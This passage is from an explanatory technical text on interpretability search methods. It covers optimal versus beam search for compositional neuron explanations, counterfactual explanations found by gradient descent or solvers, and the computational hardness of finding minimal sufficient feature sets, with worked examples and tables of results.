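- With AND or AND NOT, the overlap cannot grow beyond 100. The union is at least the 1,000 firing pixels, so the ceiling is 0.10.

If the search has already found a formula that scores 0.25, it can discard all the extensions without scoring them. With 1,198 concepts and three connectives, that is nearly 3,600 formulas.

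Ceilings have to be fairly tight to be useful. La Rosa and Gilpin tighten them by separating pixels that carry exactly one concept from pixels that carry several. The effect of each connective on single-concept pixels is known exactly. For example, joining a different concept with AND removes all of these pixels, while subtracting one with AND NOT leaves them all. Only the effect on pixels with several concepts has to be estimated.

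The search first calculates rough ceilings from totals for the whole collection, then recalculates the promising ones image by image. At each step, it works on the branch with the highest ceiling. It also calculates floors, scores that a branch is certain to reach, and discards every branch whose ceiling is below the best floor. Since no formula can score above its branch's ceiling, the formula that remains at the end must have the highest IoU. For ResNet-18 and the largest list of concepts, the search made about 128 million estimates per neuron but computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas on average.

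The table gives average times per neuron for ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts and beams of five.

| Image collection | Concepts | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, never overlapping | 0.08 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| ADE20K, extended version | 847, never overlapping | 91 seconds | 450 seconds | 12 seconds |
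| Broden | 1,198, often overlapping | 96 minutes | 99 minutes | 2 minutes |

On Broden, optimal search took longer than ordinary beam search for two other networks, at 116 minutes against 111 for AlexNet and 128 against 109 for DenseNet-161. These times are feasible, but at 96 minutes per neuron, searching the 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet-18 would take a single graphics card 34 days.

### How often beam search falls short

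La Rosa and Gilpin knew the optimal formulas, so they could directly measure how often beam search failed to find them. On Broden, about 10% to 40% of its formulas differed from the optimal ones. Overlap between concepts matters because without it, AND produces a formula that matches nothing and AND NOT changes nothing, which leaves only OR.

| Network | Beam search's formula differed | Share of these with equal IoU | Average IoU where they differed: beam search | Average IoU where they differed: optimal |
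|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

La Rosa and Gilpin count ties as non-optimal if the two formulas connect the concepts differently. Without these ties, beam search missed a higher-scoring formula for roughly 7%, 23% and 28% of neurons. The loss in IoU was small, about 5% to 7% of beam search's score.

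A formula that scores only slightly below the best one can still give a different description. For one ResNet-18 neuron, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045, while the best formula was "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with 0.051. This is the same mistake as in the 16-pixel image. For an AlexNet neuron, beam search returned "(road AND street) AND NOT white", with 0.028, and optimal search returned "(waiting room OR poolroom) AND floor", with 0.031. These two formulas describe completely different places despite their similar scores. La Rosa and Gilpin regard neurons below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so neither AlexNet formula deserves much trust. They suggest running beam search first and computing the optimum only for neurons that score above that level.

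In these failures, the search missed a better formula in a space that researchers had considered too large to search completely. This result covers only formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas mostly used ten, which allows around 10³⁵ formulas with 1,198 concepts, and nobody knows how close their explanations are to the optimum. Their beam was also twice as wide as the one La Rosa and Gilpin tested, so it may miss the best formula less often.

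### An exception that no image tests

In one of the ties, beam search's inability to revise earlier choices had another effect. It described a neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms. But the collection contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so nobody has observed that exception. It does contain flowers in dining rooms, and optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers.

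Beam search had already joined "ball pit" and "flower" when it reached "dining room", so it had to apply the exception to both rather than to "flower" alone. This did not lower the IoU, because removing dining rooms from ball pits removes no pixels.

The two formulas pick out exactly the same pixels in the collection, so IoU gives no reason to prefer the second. They disagree only about a ball pit in a dining room, where the first predicts that the neuron won't fire and the second predicts that it will. Neither prediction has been tested, but the second formula at least doesn't make an unobserved case look like a discovered exception. An investigator who still has the network could test both predictions by pasting a ball pit into a picture of a dining room.

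### What the best formula can still get wrong

La Rosa and Gilpin tested only convolutional networks, whose activation maps line up with the image. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, relate all parts of an image to one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they also spread information across the network, which makes individual concepts hard to locate. The optimal search works on any grid of ones and zeros, but there is not yet a good way to map a transformer's activations onto the pixels. Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a language network, using the words in its input as concepts. In that setting, few or no locations carry exactly one concept, so the optimal search would have looser ceilings and run more slowly.

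The search can only use concepts from a fixed list. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and inspection showed that the neuron detects vertical rails. Nobody had labeled vertical rails in the images, so even a perfect search would have missed this simple description.

The score can mislead too. It covers only the top 0.5% of activations, and Mu and Andreas judged that even in that range, 31% of the neurons they sampled responded to unrelated things. When La Rosa and colleagues divided the activations into five ranges and found a formula for each, the share of such neurons rose to about 85%. They also ran the method on untrained networks and got formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", so a formula alone doesn't show that a neuron has learned anything. IoU passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' basic tests for such scores, but correlation was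 better at identifying the right concept for neurons whose function they already knew, averaging 0.88 to IoU's 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A more thorough search is also more likely to find a formula that fits one collection of images by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proves a limit on the gap between a candidate's score on a sample and its true score. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, and shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant examples. By this formula, searching 15.4 billion formulas instead of 1,198 single concepts raises the limit by about 60%. With 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the limit for the larger search would be 0.037, nine times the average gain from optimal search on ResNet-18. Real errors may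 be much smaller than this worst-case limit, but neighbouring pixels are not independent, so millions of pixels provide less evidence than millions of independent examples would. Scoring both formulas on new images would show whether the gain is real.

Even a formula that still matches the neuron on new images describes only a correlation. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof of what causes the network's decisions, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises them for not validating that the formulas reflect the model. Mu and Andreas did test some formulas by editing images. One neuron that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and when they turned the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". They made such edits by hand for selected neurons, so it is unclear how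 many of the other formulas would pass this test.

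## Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

An explanation of a single decision can also describe what would have to change for the model to decide the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call this a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have accepted them if they earned £45,000.

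The search space is every input the model could receive, and the best candidate is the accepted input nearest to the real application. Missing that candidate can do more harm than an error in a list of important words, because the applicant may act on the explanation. If £35,000 would have been enough, an applicant told to earn £45,000 has a target that is £10,000 too high.

### Turning "nearest" into something to minimise

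Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, state the exact problem as finding the cheapest change for which the model gives the desired answer. Most programs replace that strict condition with a penalty, so that they can follow gradients. Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is the candidate, f is the model's output and y′ is the desired output. The first term shrinks as the model's output approaches the desired one, and the second shrinks as the candidate approaches the real input. The number λ sets the balance between them. If the candidate's output is still too far from the desired one when the search ends, the program raises λ and searches again.

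The distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (how far a typical person's value lies from the median). This measure puts incomes and exam results on a common scale and favours changing a few features over changing many slightly.

The smallest change depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. They then searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search gave race, coded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, some answers called for a grade average of 8.4 or −1.6. Adjusting the distance for the spread of each feature brought the grade averages back to between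 2.6 and 3.5. The optimiser worked correctly each time, and the bad answers came from the distance and from a search space that included values no student could have.

### Gradient descent on one feature

Gradient descent starts from some candidate, computes the slope of the objective there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. It stops when every direction leads uphill, so it is a form of local search.

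Suppose a lender's model scores loans by repayment period alone and accepts any that score at least 0.5. Short periods score well because they leave less time for something to go wrong, and long ones do because they keep the monthly payments low. An applicant asks for 20 months and scores 0.2. The desired output is 1, the distance is the change in months, and the score changes linearly between the rows of the table.

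| Repayment period | Score | Objective with λ = 10 | Objective with λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 0.9 | 4.1 | 4.25 |
| 17 months | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.25 |
| 18 months | 0.1 | 10.1 | 22.25 |
| 20 months (requested) | 0.2 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 26 months | 0.5 | 8.5 | 12.25 |
| 28 months | 0.6 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 30 months | 0.7 | 10.9 | 12.25 |

The nearest accepted period is 17 months. With λ = 10, descent stays at its starting point of 20 months, because an extra month adds 1 to the distance and reduces the first term by less than 0.8, while a shorter period makes both terms worse. With λ = 25, the first term falls faster, and descent moves to 28 months, where the two terms balance. The applicant learns that adding eight months would secure the loan, but not that cutting three would also secure it. Descent misses the shorter period because the sum of the two terms peaks at 18 months, between 20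 and 17.

If every period from 18 to 22 months scored 0.2, the first term would have no slope at 20 months, so descent would stay there however large λ was.

The answer also depends on where descent starts. With λ = 25, an applicant who asks for slightly less than 18 months is advised to shorten the loan to 16, and one who asks for slightly more is advised to extend it to 28. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. That works well here because 40% of starting points between 6 and 36 months lead to 16, so ten random starts would all miss it only 0.6% of the time. With dozens of features, the share of starting points that lead to the nearest accepted input may be far smaller.

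### Searches that stopped too early

Wachter and colleagues considered the choice of optimiser relatively unimportant, but it mattered when Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) reimplemented their method in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They started each search at the original input, as is common, and used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of its steps. After every 1,000 steps without success, they doubled λ. Some searches still got stuck at the starting point and never found a counterfactual. When Slack and colleagues switched to gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, those searches moved away from the starting point.

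The second optimiser succeeded on the same model and objective, so the counterfactuals existed and the first optimiser had missed them. This is clear evidence of a search failure, though Slack and colleagues mention it only as an implementation detail and say it happened "sometimes". They also show that a developer can train a model so that the search's dependence on its starting point favours one group, whose members are then advised to make changes up to 20 times smaller.

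Graph networks, which classify structures such as molecules, raise the same problem. In *Beyond Edge Deletion*, De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) use gradients to find small edits to a graph that change its classification. They warn that plain gradient descent can get trapped in a local minimum near the original graph, so they add a little random noise at the start to help it escape. The warning explains a design choice, so it is weaker evidence than a failed run would be.

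The experiments show the effect of searching too small a space. An earlier method could only remove links from a graph. On artificial graphs that either were trees or contained a cycle, it changed the classification of 50%, because no optimiser can create a cycle in a tree by removing links. A version that could also add links changed the classification of 99.7%.

Even with the larger space, De Sanctis and colleagues found counterfactuals for only 32% of the molecules in a collection of potential HIV drugs. They suggest that some failures come from local minima and others from models that have no region of the desired class near the input. A failed run of gradient descent looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the cause.

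### Following only part of the advice

A poor search can also mislead applicants who reapply. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies people who make only part of the recommended change, apply again and receive new advice. They may manage to pay off only two of four credit cards, or hope that a smaller pay rise will be enough.

Zhou proves that if the program always finds the nearest accepted input, following its advice part of the way and then asking again never takes more total effort than following the first advice in full. The proof covers the distance measure that Wachter and colleagues used, among others. When an applicant moves part of the way towards the nearest accepted input, that input is still the nearest, so the advice stays the same. The applicant may also save effort by being accepted early.

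Gradient methods offer no such protection. Zhou constructs an example in which a mortgage model accepts people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also people with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt follows the gradient towards the $40,000 target and gets halway, to $30,000 and $3,000. The gradient then leads towards the $10,000 target, and going halfway again returns the applicant to the starting point, so the cycle can repeat forever.

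Random search can waste effort in a similar way. Zhou simulates an applicant who starts midway between two accepted inputs. Each time, the applicant is advised to move toward one of them, chosen at random with the nearer one more likely, and goes half the recommended distance. In 42% of cases, at least one piece of advice undoes earlier progress. With five accepted inputs spaced evenly around the applicant, the total effort is ten times that of following the first advice in full.

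Tests on real data gave milder and more mixed results. These tests used random forests (collections of decision trees), which have no useful gradients, so they can't show how often gradient descent goes in circles. On census data, partial steps raised the total effort by as much as 80% for some search methods. On German credit data, they often lowered it, probably because the recommended changes were larger than the model required.

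### Asking a solver for the nearest counterfactual

Exact methods avoid the dependence on a starting point. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, introduced one called MACE, which turns the question into logic:

1. It translates the trained model into a formula. A decision tree becomes a list of the conditions that lead to each leaf. A neuron that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones becomes "either the input is at least zero and the output equals it, or the input is negative and the output is zero".
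2. It adds the requirements that the decision be reversed and that the distance be no more than some limit. It can also require that certain features, such as age, stay the same.
3. It gives the whole formula to a solver, which either finds an input that meets every condition or proves that there is none.
4. It halves the range of possible distances after each answer and asks again.

For the 20-month loan, the solver would find an accepted period within 8 months and another within 4, and prove that there is none within 2. Further questions would narrow the smallest change to 3 months. If distances run from 0 to 1, ten questions narrow the answer to within 0.001 and seventeen to within 0.00001. Unlike gradient descent, MACE also returns a distance within which it has proved that no counterfactual exists.

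Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on data about census respondents, borrowers and criminal defendants, explaining 500 unfavourable decisions for each combination of model and distance. MACE found a valid counterfactual every time, as did a simple alternative that looks up the nearest person in the data who got the other decision. A method designed for decision trees found counterfactuals for none of the decisions in the census data, and for 68% and 74% of those in the other two datasets.

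A third rival method used integer programming, which minimises a function when some of its variables must be whole numbers. It worked only for linear models. It found valid counterfactuals for all the borrowers and defendants but for at most 18% of the census cases. Although the solver was exact, the software could not handle some kinds of category and so described the problem to the solver incorrectly.

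MACE's counterfactuals were also closer. Averaged over all the comparisons, the distance fell by 70% on the census data, 75% for borrowers and 21% for defendants. The reduction was smaller for defendants, probably because their records have only five features, so the data often include someone similar. Karimi and colleagues did not test gradient descent, so these figures don't measure how far its counterfactuals are from the nearest ones.

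Knowing the true nearest counterfactual also lets us measure how much farther away it becomes when some changes are forbidden. For a random forest on the census data, about 20% of the nearest counterfactuals changed the person's age when distance was the sum of all changes. Forbidding changes to age doubled the distance for those people on average. Because the search was exact, this increase shows how heavily the model relied on age. With an inexact search, part of the increase could come from the search itself.

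### What exactness costs

The table gives MACE's average time per explanation at its finest precision. The ranges cover the three datasets and three ways of measuring distance. The last column compares MACE's answers with the nearest person in the data, using the sum of all changes as the distance.

| Model | Time per explanation | Reduction in distance (census, borrowers, defendants) |
|---|---|---|
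| Logistic regression | 0.7 to 25 seconds | 93%, 82%, 6% |
| Decision tree | 9 to 35 seconds | 81%, 96%, 5% |
| Random forest | 17 to 108 seconds | 82%, 97%, 6% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 100 seconds to 12 hours | 93%, 96%, 3% |

Looking up the nearest person took less than eight seconds in every case. For trees, forests and linear models, a bank could reasonably spend a minute or two to give a refused applicant the best possible advice. For the neural network, the search could take half a day, even though the network is tiny by modern standards.

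Asking more questions adds little computing time, but each question can be very hard to answer. Every neuron of this kind has two cases, so 20 of them have about a million combinations, and 800 have about 10²⁴¹. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but it isn't guaranteed to rule out enough. Slack and colleagues saw searches get stuck on networks with four layers of 200 neurons. Those neurons also respond along a smooth curve, which MACE's linear formulas can't express exactly. So the exact method couldn't be used on the models where gradient descent had failed. Karimi and colleagues used a general-purpose solver on one processor, and they expected tools designed for verifying neural networks to be faster.

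Theory gives a reason to expect such difficulty. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, prove that deciding whether any counterfactual exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed counterfactual is easy to check by running the model on it. MACE's running times on trees and forests show that many practical cases are much easier than the worst case.

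Spooner and colleagues propose Bayesian optimisation as a compromise. It builds a statistical approximation of the model from the inputs tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. The method needs no gradients and approaches the best answer over the whole input space if it runs long enough. After a limited number of tries, however, it can't guarantee that no smaller change would reverse the decision.

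Even if MACE stops early, it has the closest counterfactual found so far and the distance within which it has ruled out any other, so the applicant can see how much closer a better answer could be. Karimi and colleagues found that in many cases an early answer was closer than those of the rival methods and took less computation.

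## Finding the smallest set of features that fixes a prediction

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual, by contrast, describes a change that would reverse the answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a model to screen papers. If the model rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, those two facts are a sufficient reason for rejecting a paper, whatever its content.

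Researchers usually want the smallest sufficient reason, because people learn more about the model from a short guarantee than from a long one. The search space is every subset of the features, as it was for the words in a text. But here a candidate is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for all possible values of the other features, so even checking one candidate can be hard.

### Guarantees and near-guarantees

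Suppose a lender's model uses four yes-or-no features. It approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone with a steady job, low debt and a long credit history. One applicant has all four. The table shows how often the model would still approve if some features stayed fixed and each of the others were equally likely to be yes or no.

| Fixed features | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 56% |
| job | 63% |
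| job, low debt | 75% |
| job, low debt, long history | 100% |
| guarantor | 100% |

The guarantor alone is a sufficient reason, and so are the other three features together. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the answer with some chosen probability. If that probability is 70%, the job and the low debt are enough. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) explain in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that researchers turned to this version because a sufficient reason with a strict guarantee often needs so many features that it explains little.

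### A set with nothing to spare

Finding a sufficient reason with no spare features is much easier than finding the smallest one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) describes a greedy method that starts with every feature fixed and tries to release them one at a time. If releasing a feature would break the guarantee, the feature stays fixed. One pass is enough, because a feature that cannot be released while many others are fixed still cannot be released when fewer are.

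The result depends on the order in which the method releases features. If it releases the guarantor first, it ends with the job, the low debt and the long history. The prediction could change if any of these three were also released, but the set is still three times as large as it needs to be. If the method releases any other feature first, it ends with the guarantor alone.

With 20 features, this method makes 20 checks. Proving that a set is the smallest means ruling out every smaller set, and 20 features have about a million subsets. Many sets may also tie for smallest. If a model approves anyone with at least 10 of 20 features, and an applicant has all 20, then any 10 of them form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons.

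The greedy method can fail for probabilistic sufficient reasons. Suppose a model passes a form if two boxes match, and each box independently has a 10% chance of being ticked. Someone has ticked both, and an explanation must preserve the answer with at least 80% probability. Fixing both boxes preserves it with certainty. Releasing either one lowers the probability to 10%, so the method stops with two features. But with neither box fixed, the form passes 82% of the time, so the smallest explanation contains no features. Bassan and colleagues report that, for decision trees, it is NP-hard even to find a probabilistic sufficient reason that contains no smaller one.

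### How hard the smallest set is to find

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer several questions about models with yes-or-no features. In the table, "fast" means the time to answer a question grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set guarantee the answer? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
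| Do any k features guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features reverse the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| How many settings of the free features get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The labels name classes of problems, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class:

- **NP** contains questions where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a set of k features for a decision tree.
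- **coNP** contains questions where a computer can quickly confirm a "no". One setting of the free features that changes the answer proves that a set is not sufficient. As far as anyone knows, a "yes" has no such short proof.
- **Σ₂ᴾ** contains questions that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to other NP questions. An example is whether there is a set of k features for which every setting of the rest gives the same answer.
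- **#P** contains problems of counting solutions. Researchers widely believe that these are harder still.

The smallest set is easy to find for a linear model because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 5 points and gives 4 for a guarantor, 3 for a job, 2 for low debt and 1 for a long history. For an applicant with all four, fixing the guarantor and the job guarantees 7 points, while fixing any single feature guarantees at most 4. The smallest set therefore has two features, and a program can find it by taking the largest contributions first. Ranking features one at a time failed for "It was never dull", but it works here because no feature's effect depends on another.

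The result for decision trees is more surprising, since people can read a small tree. The tests on the path to an answer always form a sufficient reason, but often not the smallest. To prove that finding the smallest is hard, Barceló and colleagues translate a known NP-complete problem into a question about a tree. The problem is to decide, for a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop, whether k of the points can form a dominating set. A group of points is a dominating set if every point outside it has an arrow from a point inside it.

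Take four points with arrows from A to B, from A to C and from C to D. The tree has one on-or-off feature for each point and tests them in the order D, C, B, A until it finds one that is off:

- If D is off, the tree approves only if C is on.
- If C is off, it approves only if A is on.
- If B is off, it approves only if A is on.
- If A is off, it rejects, because no arrow leads to A.
- If all four are on, it approves.

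The input being explained has all four features on. Fixing A and C guarantees approval, because the tree can then stop only at B or D, and it approves in both cases. Fixing A alone does not, because the tree rejects if C and D are both off. A and C also form a dominating set, while A alone does not, because no arrow leads from A to D. In every tree built this way, the sets of features that guarantee approval are exactly the dominating sets. A fast way to find the smallest sufficient reason would therefore give a fast way to solve the dominating set problem, and so every problem in NP.

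People can take in only a few features at once, but checking even every small set quickly becomes slow, since 100 features have 75 million sets of five and 17 trillion sets of ten. Some NP-complete problems can be solved without this growth. For example, a program can decide whether some k points in a network touch every link, taking about 2ᵏ steps for each part of the network. Such a problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time may grow steeply with k, but the input size is raised to a power that does not depend on k.

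The hardest problems in the complexity classes W[1] and W[2] probably have no algorithm that confines the rapid growth in running time to the size of the set being sought. Koriche and Bounia (2026) report in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's answer is W[2]-hard, even if turning a feature on can never turn a yes into a no. Restricting the search to small sets therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

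### Rough answers are hard to guarantee too

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, extended the results for neural networks to inputs with any numerical values. They also considered three versions of the guarantee:

- In the baseline version, the other features all take one neutral value, such as black for pixels. Checking a set takes one run of the model, but finding the smallest is still NP-complete.
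- In the robust version, the other features can take any values within a set distance of the original input. Finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.
- In the probabilistic version, the problem is NPᴾᴾ-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to certain questions about probabilities.

Settling for an approximately smallest set doesn't help in the worst case. For an image with n pixels, returning all of them gives a set at most n times as large as the smallest. Bassan and colleagues prove that for the baseline and probabilistic versions, guaranteeing a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee much better than returning the whole image as n grows. For the robust version, they prove that guaranteeing anything slightly better than a factor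 of √n, which is 100 for an image with 10,000 pixels, is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

They also point out that these proofs don't directly determine how long heuristic methods take. They tested three such methods, Anchors, SIS and a gradient search, on a standard image classifier. The table also includes their own method, sufficient subset training (SST), which trains a network to output a small sufficient set along with each answer. They tested each explanation with an attack that searched for small changes to the pixels outside it that would alter the answer.

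| Method | Share of image in explanation | Explanations that survived the attack | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 seconds |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 seconds |
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 seconds |
| SST | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 seconds |

A set that passes the attack may still be insufficient, because the attack could have missed a change that alters the prediction. SST is fast because it moves the work into training, which takes about twice as much computation. It also explains a different, retrained network, which was 4.7% less accurate on these images. On film reviews, Anchors did not finish within ten minutes in 20% of cases.

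On handwritten digits, Anchors missed much smaller sets of pixels that were about as robust as the ones it found. Its sets covered 9.0% of the image on average and survived the attack 97.5% of the time. For the same network, SIS found sets that covered 2.4% and survived 98.1% of the time. Whether a set preserved the answer also depended heavily on what happened to the other pixels. When the researchers turned them all black instead of attacking them, only 16% of Anchors' sets and 46% of SIS's preserved the answer.

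### Why explaining the whole model can be easier

A sufficient reason can also cover a whole model, in which case the same features must determine the answer for every input. Bassan and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for decision trees and neural networks, this kind of reason is easier to find than a reason for one decision, because there is only one sufficient set with no unnecessary features.

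If two sets of features, S and T, each determine the answer, then the features they share are enough to determine it, provided that every combination of feature values is possible. To see why, suppose that the inputs x and z agree on every shared feature. Consider a third input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. It has the same answer as x because the two agree on S. It also agrees with z on all of T, so it has the same answer as z. Therefore x and z have the same answer.

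Releasing features one by one therefore produces the same set in any order, and that set is the smallest. This makes the problem fast to solve for decision trees, instead of NP-complete. For neural networks, its complexity falls from Σ₂ᴾ-complete to coNP-complete.

For linear models, the whole-model question is harder. If a feature is worth one point, it matters only if the other features can add up to exactly one point below the threshold. Checking this means deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is a classic hard problem.

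The strict whole-model version is often useless as an explanation, because it includes every feature that ever matters. In the loan example with a guarantor, it includes all four features. The probabilistic version can leave some out, and Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is still easier for a whole model than for one decision. This version averages the chance that the answer stays the same over all inputs. Fixing another feature can lower this chance for one input, but it never lowers the average. For the form with two boxes, the chance for the person who ticked both is 82% with neither box fixed, 10% with one fixed and 100% with both fixed. The average over everyone rises from 70% to 82% to 100%.

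The greedy method therefore works again. When the average is over a fixed collection of inputs, the method finds a set with no unnecessary features in a reasonable time for any model that runs quickly. Finding such a set for a single decision by a neural network or a collection of decision trees is still NP-hard.

### A search that succeeds

Koriche and Bounia show that a search for whole-model explanations can come with a guarantee even when the classifier is a black box. Their method looks for the k features that best determine a classifier's yes-or-no answer. To define a set's error, it takes a random input and a second one that agrees with it on the chosen features. The error is the probability that the classifier gives them different answers. The method has five steps:

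1. It treats the classifier as a weighted sum of patterns. If yes is +1 and no is −1, and both are equally likely for each feature, the patterns are products of features. A classifier that answers yes only if x₁ and x₂ are both yes equals −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂. The squares of the weights always add up to 1.
2. It turns the search for low error into a search for large weights. The error of a set K is ½(1 − W), where W is the sum of the squared weights of the patterns that use only features in K. If K contains only x₁, then W is ¼ + ¼ = ½ and the error is ¼.
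3. It finds the large weights without listing every pattern. It separates the patterns that contain x₁ from those that don't, and estimates the total squared weight of each group by running the classifier on pairs of inputs that agree on all later features. It discards any group whose total is small, splits the rest by x₂, and continues. Only a few groups can have a large total at any stage, because all the squares add up to 1.
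4. It discards features that contribute little to the patterns it has found.
5. It searches the remaining features exhaustively for the best set of k.

Repeatedly splitting the patterns into groups works for an exclusive-or because all of its weight lies on one pattern. No single feature shows a signal, but at each split the group containing that pattern has the full weight.

With d features of at most c values each and an explanation of k features, the running time is polynomial in d, (ck/ε)ᵏ and ln(1/δ). ε is how far the error may exceed the lowest possible error, and δ is the probability that the method fails to get that close. The power of d doesn't grow with k, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The method can still need many samples, because their number grows as c²ᵏ/ε⁴. If the features are yes-or-no, adding one to the explanation quadruples the number of samples. Halving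 ε multiplies it by 16.

Koriche and Bounia compared the method with greedy selection, which adds features one at a time. In one test, the classifier computed the exclusive-or of 3 out of 16 features, with 5% of its answers reversed. The best possible error was about 0.093. The new method found the best set for every ε from 0.20 to 0.45. Greedy selection missed it in most runs, and its error averaged almost 0.4 above the optimum, close to the worst possible result.

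Another test included a decoy feature that determined the answer by itself when it was on. When it was off, the answer was an exclusive-or of other features. Greedy selection picked the decoy and then stopped, because no other single feature lowered the error. It stopped there in 28 of 30 runs for explanations of three or more features. The new method found the best set in all 40 of its runs.

The difference was much smaller on real data. Koriche and Bounia trained small neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, converted to yes-or-no form. They looked for explanations of one to five features and computed the optimum for comparison.

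| | Spectral method | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the optimum | 246 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Largest excess error | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Cases in which all runs agreed | 45 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Time for five features | 4 to 41 minutes | less than a second |

Greedy selection missed the optimum more often than the slower method, but never by much. For a network that classified tic-tac-toe boards, the best pair of features was the centre and a corner. Greedy selection always chose the centre first, then picked the wrong corner in three of six runs. Someone who wants a low error may not need the slower method, but it is more useful for getting the same explanation every time.

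The theoretical guarantee was also weak in these tests. With ε at 0.35, it allowed an error up to 0.35 above the optimum. For five features on the tic-tac-toe data, the best error was 0.249, so the guarantee allowed an error up to 0.599. Since the error can never exceed 0.5, this ruled out nothing. The evidence that the method works comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

### What makes the search manageable

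The method needs pairs of inputs that agree on some features and differ on others, so the investigator must be able to choose inputs and run the classifier on them. A log of past cases would rarely contain enough such pairs, and no fast method is known for finding the features in a noisy exclusive-or from a log alone. The noise in this test was also permanent, because the reversed answers were part of the classifier, but being able to choose inputs made the problem easy.

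The method also assumes that features vary independently, which is often false. For the network trained on data about criminal defendants, the best three features were whether the person was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. The method therefore averages over an imaginary population that includes people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the explanation that is optimal for that population may not be optimal for real defendants.

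Finally, the explanation has to be small and cover the whole model. With about 60 features, a run took several hours, and the classifier's weight was spread over so many features that the method discarded all of them in step 4. Since the score is an average over inputs, a low error doesn't guarantee that the chosen features determine any particular person's decision.

### What hardness means for a real model

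If P and NP differ, a hardness proof rules out any method that is both fast and correct for every model in a class. The proof for decision trees uses trees that encode a puzzle about points connected by arrows, and a tree trained on loan records may not resemble them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed the worst case, and suggest looking for properties that determine how hard particular models are in practice.

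The computational hardness of finding the smallest set is weak evidence about why a particular search failed. For handwritten digits, Anchors returned needlessly large sets of features, although another heuristic could find smaller ones. But success on some models doesn't show that the search is easy on others, and a heuristic that finds a small set usually can't prove that it is the smallest.

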